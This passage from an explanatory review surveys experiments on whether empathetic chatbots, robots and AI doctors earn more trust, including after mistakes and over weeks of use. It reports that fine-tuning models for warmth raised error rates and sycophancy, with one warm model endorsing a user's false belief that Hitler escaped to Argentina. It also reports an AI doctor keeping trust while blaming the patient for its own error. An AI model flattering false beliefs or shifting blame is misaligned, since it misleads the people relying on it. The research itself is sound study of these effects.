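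Three of the chatbots added empathetic phrases three or four times during the conversation. One claimed understanding ("I can empathize well with your situation now"), one expressed sympathy ("I feel sorry for you"), and one offered help ("I will give my best to help you"). The fourth added no such phrases. The claim of understanding could express either cognitive or affective empathy.

Participants rated the chatbot's warmth, their trust in it, and its authenticity. The five statements about authenticity include "I sometimes felt the chatbot was faking out" and "The chatbot was play-acting just to please patients", and agreeing with either lowered the score. Seitz expected claims of understanding or sympathy to seem inauthentic, since few people think that a chatbot can feel anything, but expected an offer of help to seem authentic.

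In the second experiment, with 345 people, the chatbot had a doctor's photograph and the name Jan. In the third, 361 people watched a video of almost the same conversation between a patient and a human physician. The table gives the path estimates, which show how much each step in the chain changes the next.

| Path | Study 1: plain chatbot | Study 2: chatbot called Jan | Study 3: human physician |
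|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding → warmth | +0.68 | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| Sympathy → warmth | +0.71 | +0.39 | +0.54 |
| Offer of help → warmth | +0.56 | +0.46 | +0.37 |
| Understanding → authenticity | −1.02 | −0.78 | +0.12* |
| Sympathy → authenticity | −0.90 | −0.75 | −0.11* |
| Offer of help → authenticity | −0.54 | −0.15* | −0.06* |
| Warmth → trust | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Authenticity → trust | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

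\* Not statistically significant.

The first six rows compare each empathetic agent with the one that added nothing, in points on a seven-point scale. The last two rows give the difference in trust associated with one extra point of warmth or authenticity. Multiplying an agent's effect on either trait by the matching difference in trust gives the contribution to trust through that trait. In the first study, claims of understanding raised warmth by 0.68, which adds 0.68 × 0.36 = 0.24 points of trust. They also lowered authenticity by 1.02, which subtracts 1.02 × 0.28 = 0.29 points. The gain and the loss roughly cancel, as they do for sympathy. Offers of help did best in the second study, where they added 0.21 points through warmth and subtracted only 0.04 through authenticity.

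Seitz compared trust in the four chatbots directly and found no significant difference in either study. People who encountered an empathetic chatbot did not trust it detectably more than people who encountered a plain one. The F statistic, which averages about 1 when groups differ only by chance, was 0.20 in the first study and 0.56 in the second.

Seitz explains this by the two opposing paths, and the human physician condition tests that explanation. Nobody found the physician's sympathy fake, so only the gain in trust remained. By the same calculation, trust in the empathetic physicians should have been 0.2 to 0.3 of a point higher, but the direct comparison again found no significant difference (F = 0.20). The study could have missed a gain of that size, but the result suggests that a loss of authenticity is not the only reason empathy failed to raise trust in the chatbots.

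A weakness in the last two rows of the table may explain the missing gain. Seitz assigned the phrases at random, so the phrases caused the changes in warmth and authenticity. But warmth and authenticity were not assigned. Participants rated them in the same questionnaire as trust, and someone who liked the idea of a medical chatbot would tend to rate everything highly. When Seitz controlled for general attitudes, the links from warmth and authenticity to trust shrank by roughly 40 to 50 per cent in all three studies. Controlling for other reasons for generous ratings might shrink them further. The model also allows empathy to affect trust only through warmth and authenticity, so it would miss any other path, such as a sympathetic agent seeming less expert.

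Offering practical help is the safest of the three styles on this evidence, but it may still reduce authenticity. In the first study, an offer of help reduced authenticity about half as much as a claim of understanding did. In the second, the reduction was too small to detect, mainly because the chatbot without empathetic phrases scored lower. Its authenticity score fell from 5.45 to 4.97 once it had a human name and face, while the helpful chatbot's score changed little, from 4.90 to 4.82. When Seitz combined the two studies, the name and photograph did not significantly change the effect of empathy on authenticity, so the difference between the studies may be chance.

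These chatbots also used their empathetic phrases whatever the user had said. Anyone who reads "I can well understand your concerns" after pressing a button has reason to doubt it. Seitz suggests that such phrases might seem more authentic if a chatbot used them only after correctly recognising how someone felt. A language model can do this to some extent by naming the particular worry in the user's message.

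### Understanding and shared feeling

Kadambi and colleagues tested cognitive and affective empathy separately, with Google's Gemini 2.0 as the chatbot. Each participant typed questions about one of four topics: biology, nineteenth-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. One group of 57 people tried nine combinations of cognitive and affective empathy, and another group of 58 tried nine combinations of warmth and competence. Participants had two exchanges with the chatbot under each combination and then rated it.

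| Change in trust, on a 7-point scale | Minimal to medium | Medium to maximal | Minimal to maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +0.34 | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | +0.06* | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | −0.02* | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

\* Not statistically significant.

Cognitive empathy raised trust, but only up to the medium setting, and affective empathy had no such effect. On these figures, a developer whose chatbot is already moderately understanding would not increase trust by making it more so.

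Competence mattered far more, but most of its 2.31-point effect came from moving from minimal to medium competence. A model instructed to show minimal competence gives poor answers, and few operators would release such a chatbot. The instructions also changed perceived competence much more than cognitive empathy. From minimal to maximal, perceived competence rose by 2.97 points, while ratings of how well the AI took the user's perspective rose by only 0.31. The step from medium to maximal is closer to a choice that a real developer faces. At that step, competence still added a third of a point, while neither warmth nor empathy had a detectable effect.

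Competence may explain the gain from cognitive empathy, because that setting also raised the chatbot's perceived competence by 0.80 of a point. In the other group, each extra point of perceived competence went with about 0.78 of a point of trust (2.31 ÷ 2.97). At that rate, the 0.80 increase would raise trust by 0.62, more than the actual rise of 0.50. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the two groups would respond alike, but it suggests that competence could account for the whole gain. The cognitive setting also made the answers seem more useful and less frustrating, as better answers would.

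The maximal affective empathy setting raised perceived warmth by 1.31 points. In the warmth group, each extra point of perceived warmth went with about 0.21 of a point more trust, so affective empathy should have raised trust by about 0.28 of a point. It may have lost this gain by seeming fake, as Seitz's chatbots did, but Kadambi and colleagues did not ask about authenticity. Perceived competence was also 0.25 of a point lower at the maximal setting than at the minimal one. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would cancel most of the gain from warmth.

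The study may also have been a poor test of affective empathy. Of the 57 people who tested it, 28 asked about biology or history, where there is little feeling to share, and only nine asked for relationship advice. Trust was about the same for personal and factual topics, but nine people were probably too few to show whether shared feeling builds trust when someone is unhappy.

Participants also encountered nine versions of the same chatbot in quick succession, which made them easy to compare. This may help explain why cognitive empathy raised trust here when none of Seitz's phrases did. Participants in the eye-tracking study of medical chatbots could compare versions just as easily, and empathetic replies raised trust there too.

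### Empathy for an angry user

Brunswicker and colleagues built a chatbot for tenants and found that empathetic wording raised trust for some people but not others. The 277 participants, Chicago residents from a university's pool of psychology volunteers, imagined that their landlord had kept their deposit. Some read a plain account of the facts. Others read a version meant to make them angry, with capital letters, exclamation marks, a winter heating failure and a landlord who did not reply. Each participant then used the empathetic chatbot, a neutral chatbot or a page of frequently asked questions. Trust was the sum of four ratings, apparently on a scale from 4 to 28.

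| Average trust | Plain account | Angry account |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic chatbot | 17.58 | 15.23 |
| Neutral chatbot | 15.57 | 15.70 |
| Page of questions and answers | 16.30 | 16.77 |

Among people who read the plain account, empathetic wording raised trust by 2.01 points. The reported statistics imply a standard deviation of about 3.7, so the effect is roughly d = 0.54, larger than the averages in the two reviews. Among people who read the angry account, the empathetic chatbot scored 0.47 points lower than the neutral one, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = .024). The researchers had predicted that angry people would benefit most from empathy.

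A likely reason is that the wording did not address the anger. An assurance that the chatbot truly cares is pleasant to read in a calm mood, but may irritate someone who has spent weeks asking for their money. The angry readers gave their highest trust scores to the page of questions and answers, which contained no expressions of empathy. A chatbot that acknowledged the anger and went straight to the landlord's legal duties might have done better, but the experiment did not include one.

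The study's empathetic chatbot was also more polite and cooperative, which may have contributed to the gain. In addition, one of the paper's tables contradicts the text about which groups received the angry account and which used the empathetic chatbot. The results section uses one version throughout, so the mistake is probably only in the description. If it were in the data, the finding about anger would not hold.

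### Feeling supported and trusting

*Should Machines Express Sympathy and Empathy?* (Liu and Sundar, 2018) reports two experiments with a chatbot that gave medical advice on a sensitive personal matter. The chatbot either gave advice alone or added sympathy, an acknowledgement of the user's feelings (cognitive empathy) or a statement that it understood those feelings (affective empathy). According to Seitz's summary, sympathy and affective empathy made people feel more supported than cognitive empathy did. Kadambi and colleagues found the reverse order for trust.

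Part of the disagreement may arise because the two experiments tested different statements under the name "affective empathy." For Liu and Sundar, the term covered a chatbot saying that it understands how someone feels, but the prompt that Kadambi and colleagues wrote for it asked for shared emotion.

But support and trust are also different outcomes. A user receives support during the conversation, while trust is a willingness to depend on the agent afterwards. Someone waiting for a biopsy result may find that a chatbot's "I am so sorry you are going through this" makes the night easier, and still want a doctor to read the pathology report. They can feel comforted without thinking the chatbot is good at medicine. People can take comfort from a printed card, so they may not even need to believe that the chatbot is sorry.

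It is unclear how people's beliefs about machines affect their response to expressed empathy. Liu and Sundar found that sympathy and empathy helped most among people who doubted that machines have social abilities. Penn State's account of the study adds that sympathetic machines might unsettle people who already believe machines have these abilities. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) similarly argue that AI support after minor upsets can be more effective because people expect AI to have little capacity for emotion. Seitz argues that the same belief makes a chatbot's sympathy seem fake. These explanations could both be true of one person, who is pleasantly surprised by a machine's kind reply but also regards it as an act, and who would therefore report more support without reporting more trust.

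Kadambi and colleagues' results fit this distinction. Affective empathy raised ratings of how human their chatbot seemed by 0.49 points and of how close people felt to it by 0.27 points. It had no detectable effect on trust, how useful the answers seemed, or how frustrating the chatbot was. Similarly, in Qin and colleagues' pooled results, better communication improved people's mood but did not detectably increase their use of the agent.

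People can also like a partner less without trusting it measurably less. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies of how people respond to artificial agents and to human partners who perform equally well. On average, people found the agents less likeable and less competent, but did not trust them significantly less. The evidence for equal trust was strong where researchers had observed behaviour, such as taking a risk that depended on the partner, but ambiguous for what people said about their trust, which varied widely from study to study. These findings do not concern empathy directly.

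The main evidence on the other side is an experiment by Brave and colleagues, in which people felt more supported by an agent and rated it more trustworthy when it expressed emotion about them. The agent had a face, which may have made its concern more believable. Or people may have taken "trustworthy" to mean well-meaning, which is close to feeling supported, rather than likely to give good advice. A single rating of trust cannot separate these meanings, and the one question that Kadambi and colleagues asked has the same weakness.

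### Imagined patients with little to lose

Almost all the participants in the detailed experiments were young and healthy. Their average age was 26 in both of Seitz's chatbot studies and 21 in the study by Kadambi and colleagues. Qin and colleagues found that the effect on evaluations did not depend on participants' age. But they compared the average ages of studies, the highest of which was 52, so their finding is weak evidence about older individuals. An older patient who rarely uses chatbots might be less willing to believe one that claims to understand, or more impressed by it.

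The situations were also mostly imaginary. Seitz's participants had no chest pain, and the chatbot told them that the frightening explanation was the least likely. The tenants' landlord was fictional. Qin and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with a working chatbot and those with recorded conversations, and concluded that recordings are good enough for pilot studies. But they estimated the difference at −0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.52, so live conversation could weaken or strengthen the effect by more than the average effect of 0.45.

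Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires having something to lose, and these participants lost nothing if they trusted the wrong chatbot. This limits the negative and positive results equally. A person in real pain might find a stock phrase more insulting than a student does, or might be so relieved by a kind word that authenticity hardly matters. With something at stake, they might also pay closer attention to the quality of the advice, which would make competence matter even more.

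## Does the trust survive mistakes and weeks of use?

Most of the trust ratings so far came from people who had spent a few minutes with an agent and had not caught it in a mistake. Anyone who uses an agent for longer will eventually find that it has misunderstood them or told them something false. Suppose a chatbot has comforted our user all week and told them that the clinic will ring on Friday with the biopsy result. The user waits all day, then learns that patients have to ring the clinic themselves. The week of kindness could make the user's trust fall further than it otherwise would, or could protect it.

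### Two predictions about an error

One view is that empathy makes trust fragile. An agent that seems to understand people also seems more capable in general, so users expect more of it and are more disappointed by the same mistake. *Could more human AI undermine trust*, an article from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, adds that people dislike being betrayed. If an AI seems to act with a will of its own, its failure feels more like a betrayal than a tool's failure would.

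On the second view, empathy makes trust resilient, because people forgive those they like and may attribute a well-meaning agent's mistake to bad luck.

A simple formula shows how the two views are related. Let E be how well the user expects the agent to perform, P how well it does perform, and k how harshly the user reacts to each point of disappointment. When E is greater than P,

loss of trust = k × (E − P)

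The first view holds that empathy raises E, the performance users expect, and the second that it lowers k, the trust they lose for each point of shortfall. Both could be true. Suppose a user expects a plain agent to perform at 5 on some scale, it performs at 4, and k is 1, so trust falls by one point. If empathy raises the expectation to 5.5 and the agent still performs at 4, the shortfall grows to 1.5. The empathetic agent then loses less trust than the plain one only if empathy also lowers k by more than a third, to below about 0.67. If an agent performs as well as the user expected, neither view predicts a loss of trust.

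A larger fall in trust also does not necessarily mean lower trust afterwards. If trust in one agent falls from 5.5 to 4.5 and trust in another falls from 5 to 4.5, the first has lost more trust, but both end at the same level. These cases look identical in a study that measures trust only after the error.

### When the empathy is the mistake

An agent can get the facts right and still misread the user's feelings. Cramer and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots* (2010), a survey experiment in which 133 participants watched videos of a robot responding to a positive or negative situation. The robot's response matched the user's feelings, was neutral, or was inaccurate.

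People trusted the robot less when its response did not fit the feeling. But in the negative situations, they rated its empathic ability higher when it responded as if the situation were positive, possibly because a cheerful response to bad news can look like encouragement. Because these mismatched responses came with higher perceived empathy but lower trust, neither measure can substitute for the other.

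This matters for language models, which often miss feelings that users don't state openly. If our user writes "so that's great" and the chatbot answers brightly, an onlooker may find the reply warm, so a developer who measured only perceived empathy could miss the damage to trust. However, the study had only about 22 people per version, and they were watching a video. Someone whose own fear has just been misread may rate the robot's empathy lower.

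### Advice that gets worse

The best-known evidence that trust can survive mistakes concerns agents that look human, whether or not they show empathy. *Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like, and the difference was larger when there was more uncertainty. When the agents also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared. This suggests that a plain computer can get much of the same benefit by responding well to its own errors.

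The result has been hard to repeat. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) asked 60 people to guess the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The study therefore measured both how much people said they trusted the advice and whether it changed their answers. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100% to 67.5%, then 50%, then zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

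Even if the original finding holds, it is not clearly good for users. When an adviser keeps getting worse, calibrated trust should fall quickly, and people who go on trusting a human-like agent will accept more wrong answers. Forgiveness helps the user only when the mistake was an exception. Our user would lose something by abandoning a chatbot that was wrong about the clinic's phone policy but is usually right, but would do better to stop asking one that regularly invents facts about clinics.

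### Angry customers and a chatbot called Jamie

The clearest evidence that this trust is fragile comes from customer service. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of chatbots with and without human features. The studies measured satisfaction, opinions of the company and intentions to buy, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust. But they also measured what people expected beforehand, which few studies of empathy do.

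In one experiment, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken just before a trip. Some read a plain account, and others read one that added a late delivery, a long wait on hold and transfers between staff. Everyone then used either the "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and called itself "I". Both services asked the same questions and ended by saying that a representative would contact them. Another experiment used the same method with a sad story.

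| Satisfaction, out of 5 stars | Automated Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral story | 3.16 | 3.44* |
| Angry story | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad story | 1.90 | 2.53 |

\* The difference from the Automated Center was not statistically significant.

Angry people rated the chatbot half a star lower when it had a human name and face, while sad people rated it more than half a star higher. Crolic and colleagues argue that anger, unlike sadness, makes people look for someone to blame and punish. In the formula, anger raises k.

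A later experiment measured the gap between expectation and performance. Before the chat, people rated how much they expected the chatbot to take action, be proactive and "say things to calm me down". Afterwards, they rated how much it had done these things.

| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Automated Center | Jamie |
|---|---|---|
| Expected beforehand | 4.94 | 5.50 |
| Judged afterwards | 4.09 | 3.88 |
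| Gap | 0.85 | 1.62 |

The two chatbots did the same things, but Jamie's human features almost doubled the gap. Customers would have had to react about half as harshly to each point of disappointment for Jamie to lose no more goodwill than the Automated Center. Angry people's average intention to buy the camera was 2.73 with Jamie and 3.57 with the Automated Center. Calm people had been let down too, but the human features made no detectable difference to their intention to buy. The evidence that expectations cause the harm is weaker than these averages suggest, because the test of whether anger strengthened that effect was not significant.

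Two other results support the explanation. When the chatbot fully answered angry customers' questions, Jamie's face and name did not detectably harm their opinion of the company. In the last experiment, some people first read a warning that the chatbot would do its best but not to "get your hopes too high". The warning lowered expectations of Jamie from 5.34 to 3.73, about the same as for the Automated Center, and the penalty for being human-like faded.

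Crolic and colleagues also analysed 461,689 real conversations with a mobile phone company's chatbot, which had a woman's name, a cartoon face and a list of likes and dislikes. Customers who used angry words gave lower ratings if they also addressed the chatbot by name. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments because only about 7.5% of the conversations had a rating, the result barely reached significance, and angry people may use a name sarcastically.

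None of these chatbots expressed empathy, so applying the results to empathetic agents means assuming that a caring manner raises expectations as a name and face do. Some evidence supports this assumption. Brunswicker and colleagues found that empathetic wording raised trust in a tenants' chatbot among calm readers but not angry ones, though that chatbot had not made a mistake.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, reached the opposite conclusion about human-like chatbots. They ran three experiments, with 641 people in total, in which a restaurant booking or a doctor's appointment went wrong. People were more inclined to avoid the brand after a chatbot failed than after a human did, but the difference was smaller if the chatbot was human-like. It was smaller still if the human-like chatbot had a social style rather than a brisk, task-focused one. The researchers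 describe the social style as using empathy, friendliness and warmth.

The two sets of results may differ because of when the customers became upset. Crolic and colleagues' angry customers had suffered delays and unhelpful staff before they used the chatbot, and they wanted it to put things right. Kuanr and colleagues' participants were reacting to the chatbot's own failure. A friendly manner might soften a first disappointment but annoy someone who arrives with a grievance. Testing this would require varying the customer's mood and the chatbot's style in the same experiment.

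### Saying sorry

An agent can also wait until it has made a mistake to express empathy. Cameron, de Saille and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of social-cognitive recovery strategies on likability, capability and trust*, filmed a wheeled robot guiding a visitor through a university building. The robot followed another passenger out of the lift on the wrong floor, explored, returned to the lift and eventually reached the right room. Each of the 326 participants saw one of four versions, in which the robot apologised, explained how it could tell that it was on the wrong floor, did both, or said nothing about the mistake.

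| Rating | Effect of apologising | Effect of explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, out of 5 | +0.29 | No detectable effect |
| Capability, out of 5 | −0.25 | +0.18 |
| Trust in its performance, out of 7 | −0.34 | No detectable effect |
| Deceitfulness, out of 7 | None reported | −0.31 |
| Intention to use it, out of 7 | +0.33 | No detectable effect |

The apology made people like the robot more and want to use it more, but trust its performance less. The apology may have drawn attention to the error. Viewers of the silent robot saw it turn back and find the room, and some may not have thought of the detour as a failure. The effects were all small, and the robot made a mistake in every version, so the experiment cannot show how much the error reduced trust or how much of that trust the apology restored.

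Cameron and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate how well 16 words, such as "reliable", "honest" and "misleading", described the robot. Fourteen of the words fell into three groups, which they called performance, integrity and deceit. "Trustworthy" fell into the performance group but was nearly as closely linked to the integrity words. A single rating of trustworthiness can therefore mix judgements of skill and honesty, and an apology can affect the two differently.

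Our user got the wrong information from a source that also gives medical advice, where a mistake could do more harm. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, studied such a case with 512 people in China, nearly all of them regular users of AI doctors. Participants rated their trust in AI doctors at the start, again after reading a conversation in which an AI doctor gave faulty advice about fish oil supplements, and a third time after reading the same conversation with a response to the error added.

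Average trust in the AI doctor fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale after an error, then rose to 3.88 after its responses, a recovery of about a third of the loss. Some responses gave information, such as a safe daily dose and links to further reading. Others offered comfort, such as "I truly understand your concern about your health". The AI doctor appeared either as a human-like figure or in an ordinary chat window.

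| Trust after the response | Information | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 3.73 | 3.72 |
| Human-like doctor | 3.81 | 4.26 |

Comfort helped more than information only when the AI doctor looked human. The researchers had expected information to work better overall, because people with a medical question mainly need an answer. One of the three statements used to measure trust was about benevolence, saying that AI doctors are willing to look after patients' health interests. Comforting words could raise agreement with it without making anyone more confident in the advice.

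The AI doctor also explained its error, either by admitting that it had retrieved inaccurate information or by telling the patient that they had not provided enough. In the ordinary chat window, blaming the patient led to lower trust than accepting responsibility (3.49 against 3.96). When the doctor looked human, there was almost no difference (4.06 against 4.01). Of the eight groups, average trust was highest (4.38) for a human-like doctor that blamed the patient and then offered comfort, though with about 64 people in each group, this lead could be due to chance. The original advice was equally wrong in every version. A kind manner and a human appearance can thus help an agent keep trust while it shifts the blame, which is bad for patients even if the repair works.

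Chen and colleagues had no control group that reread the conversation without a response to the error. Some of the recovery in trust may therefore have come from rereading, or from participants guessing that their third rating ought to be higher. Because the empathy came after the mistake, the experiment also cannot show whether an empathetic agent loses less trust when it makes a mistake.

Tsumura and Yamada's *Making a human's trust repair for an agent* (2024) is a more direct test, tracking 200 participants' trust in an agent through five phases of successes and failures. Trust recovered when the agent behaved empathetically, which supports the view that trust is resilient. But the "empathic behaviour" consisted of gestures and statements of personal information, so the agent was largely talking about itself. In the older experiment by Brave and colleagues, an agent's emotions about the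 user increased trust, but its emotions about itself did not. Trust may therefore have recovered because the agent was livelier and more sociable, and it remains uncertain whether attention to the user's feelings would have the same effect.

Attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective as mistakes accumulate. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied it, explained it or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these strategies fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. According to Tsumura and Yamada's summary, perceived competence and integrity did not fully recover. The summary does not list benevolence, the third quality in the model of Mayer and colleagues, which makes sense if people can still believe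 that a robot means well after they stop believing that it can do the job.

### Which mistakes people forgive

These findings fit together better if the two views apply to different users. The view that trust is fragile fits people who arrive angry, want a particular result and don't get it. The view that trust is resilient has more support where people are sad or newly disappointed and the agent has failed only once. Most users of a patient-support agent will be frightened or unhappy, while many users of a complaints agent will be angry, so the same manner could help the patient-support agent and harm the complaints agent. However, none of these experiments studied fear, so it is a guess that frightened people would react more like sad people than angry ones.

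The effect also depends on the kind of trust. Apologies and comfort made people like an agent more, want to use it more or feel slightly more trust overall, but an apology lowered trust in the guide robot's performance. Our user might forgive the chatbot for the wasted Friday, return to it that evening for company, and never again rely on what it says about the clinic. That would be sensible, but a single trust score wouldn't show the difference between these kinds of trust.

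One low-risk option for designers is to lower expectations before anything goes wrong. A chatbot that comforts our user could also say that it doesn't know how this clinic gives out results. In the experiments by Crolic and colleagues, a similar warning removed the extra expectations that a human name and face had created. Explaining an error also looks safer than only apologising, since the guide robot that explained itself seemed more capable and less deceitful. An apology can also seem fake, as chatbots' expressions of sympathy can.

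### A month with an exercise coach

Trust can change over time for reasons other than mistakes. Users may grow attached to an agent or tire of its phrases, and the company may alter or withdraw it within a month. Yet most experiments end within an hour. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports a recent example in which 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes, and those with a warm, empathetic chatbot felt closer to it. The researchers caution that a single chat may not reflect how such a relationship develops.

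*Towards Caring Machines* (Bickmore and Picard, 2004) reports one of the first longer studies. People used Laura, an animated exercise coach, at home for about ten minutes a day for a month. Laura gave feedback on their exercise, helped them overcome obstacles and followed up on their promises. For 33 people, Laura also behaved in a caring way. If someone felt too ill to exercise, for example, it responded with sympathy and a concerned face. It also made small talk and referred to earlier conversations and the time spent apart. For 27 others, Laura gave the same health advice without any of this.

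After four weeks, people who used the caring version of Laura agreed more with the statement "Laura and I trust one another" (roughly d = 0.5, based on the reported statistics). They were also more willing to continue working with Laura. When they could choose how to say goodbye, 69% picked "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye", compared with 35% of the other group.

Most of the participants were MIT students, and they did not think that a program had feelings. When asked whether Laura cared about them, one answered, "Yes, as much as a computer can care." Another said, "Personally I detested Laura." Caring behaviour can evidently benefit some people for a month even when they don't believe the program has feelings.

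The statement about trust comes from the part of a psychotherapy questionnaire that measures the emotional bond between therapist and patient, alongside statements such as that Laura likes the participant. It therefore measures trust based on closeness, which caring behaviour should raise almost by definition. The difference was only just significant, and the statement was one of four chosen for the paper because they concerned caring. The researchers present answers only from the end of the month, so the results do not show whether trust had been rising or falling. They also did not make Laura give bad advice, so the study did not test whether trust survives mistakes.

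### Five evenings with ChatGPT

Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked about reliability in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*. They had 52 people, recruited through a university in Singapore, talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday. A standard prompt made its replies friendly, and participants kept to one chat window all week. In another week, they wrote a journal instead. About half did the chatbot week first.

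| Average rating | After the chatbot week | After the journal week | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy of AI, 0 to 100 | 67.80 | 51.62 | 0.74 |
| Trust in AI, 1 to 5 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 0.08 |
| Perceived intelligence of AI, 1 to 5 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0.01 |

Perceived empathy was much higher after the week with the chatbot, but trust was almost the same. The Bayes factor for trust, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 0.18. This means the results were between five and six times as likely if there was no difference as under the range of differences the test considered. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust ran from −0.11 to 0.21 of a point, so a large effect on this measure is unlikely.

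These results are compatible with Bickmore and Picard's because the two studies asked very different questions. Ho and colleagues asked people, for example, how strongly they agreed that AI is highly reliable and never gets things wrong. Five friendly conversations give people little reason to change their minds about that. Ho and colleagues' empathy questionnaire also covers trust, along with understanding and emotional responsiveness, so some closeness-based trust may have increased and appeared in the empathy score.

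The design could also have hidden a change in trust. The researchers did not measure trust before the study began, so they could only compare the chatbot week with the journaling week. For people who used the chatbot first, a lasting increase in trust would have raised both scores, and the comparison would have missed it. There was also no week with a neutral chatbot, so the increase in perceived empathy might have come from using ChatGPT every evening, whatever its manner.

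Neither study followed trust from week to week or included a planned mistake, and the experiments that did include mistakes each lasted a single session. Long-term evidence is also scarce in related research. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, identified five studies of human-like design and trust, only one of which concerned long-term use. That study found that people who saw their voice assistant as more human-like also trusted its integrity more. But it surveyed existing users, so it may well have missed people who lost trust in their assistant because of its mistakes and stopped using it.

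## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

In the experiments on trust after mistakes, researchers decided in advance when the agent would be wrong. But making a real language model warmer may change how often it is wrong, because fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that produce its factual answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and found that all five then made more mistakes.

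### Rewriting the replies

The training data came from 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. The conversations contained 3,667 replies and covered six kinds of request equally, including factual questions, creative writing and advice. GPT-4o rewrote every reply to sound warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, includes the instructions, which were to make each reply read as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate feelings and use "we", but keep every fact. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that the facts had been kept.

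They then trained Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the warm replies, going through the data twice. To confirm that the models had become warmer, they used an older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is after two kinds of opening. In simplified form,

warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The score is higher for text that sounds more like a friend than a stranger. Human raters also judged the trained models' replies to be warmer.

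### Questions, feelings and wrong beliefs

Each model answered four sets of questions in its own words, before and after the training.

| Question set | What it tests | Questions | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
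| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

GPT-4o marked the answers and was told to accept an answer if any part of it matched the correct one. On a sample of 235 answers, GPT-4o agreed with one researcher 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 96% of the time. The error rates exclude refusals, except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct.

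The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake, and others stated a wrong belief. Similarly, our user might write: "Nothing seems to be going right. Can I take this herbal remedy with my prescription? I think herbal remedies never interact with medicines."

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
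|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the chatbot | 5.24 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 |

In one example, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and added that they thought he had. The original model said Hitler had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model replied, "Many believe that Adolf Hitler did indeed escape", and mentioned declassified documents that supposedly supported this.

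Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11 points. In the same analysis, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the wrong belief added about 3.4. The effect of sadness also varied widely between models. In Ibrahim and colleagues' results for each model, sadness widened the gap from 9.7 to 20.8 points for Qwen-32b, and from almost nothing to 13.0 for Llama-8b. It also widened the gap for Llama-70b, but narrowed it for GPT-4o (from 4.1 to 2.3) and Mistral-Small (from 15.1 to 9.2).

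### Why the abstract gives 10 to 30 points

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, which seems to contradict the average increase of 7.43 points. The breakdown by model suggests that the abstract's range describes the worse cases. The breakdown covers 90 combinations of model and message type, each averaged over the four question sets. The increase in errors runs from 0.25 points, for Llama-8b on plain questions, to 27.5, for Qwen-32b when a sad user stated a wrong belief. Only about a third of the combinations reach 10 points, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32b or Mistral-Small. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, the increase was roughly 2 to 8 points.

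Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more errors. A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, says that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", while the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* correctly gives the range in percentage points. The first wording understates the effect, because the relative increase in errors averaged about 60% across the question sets.

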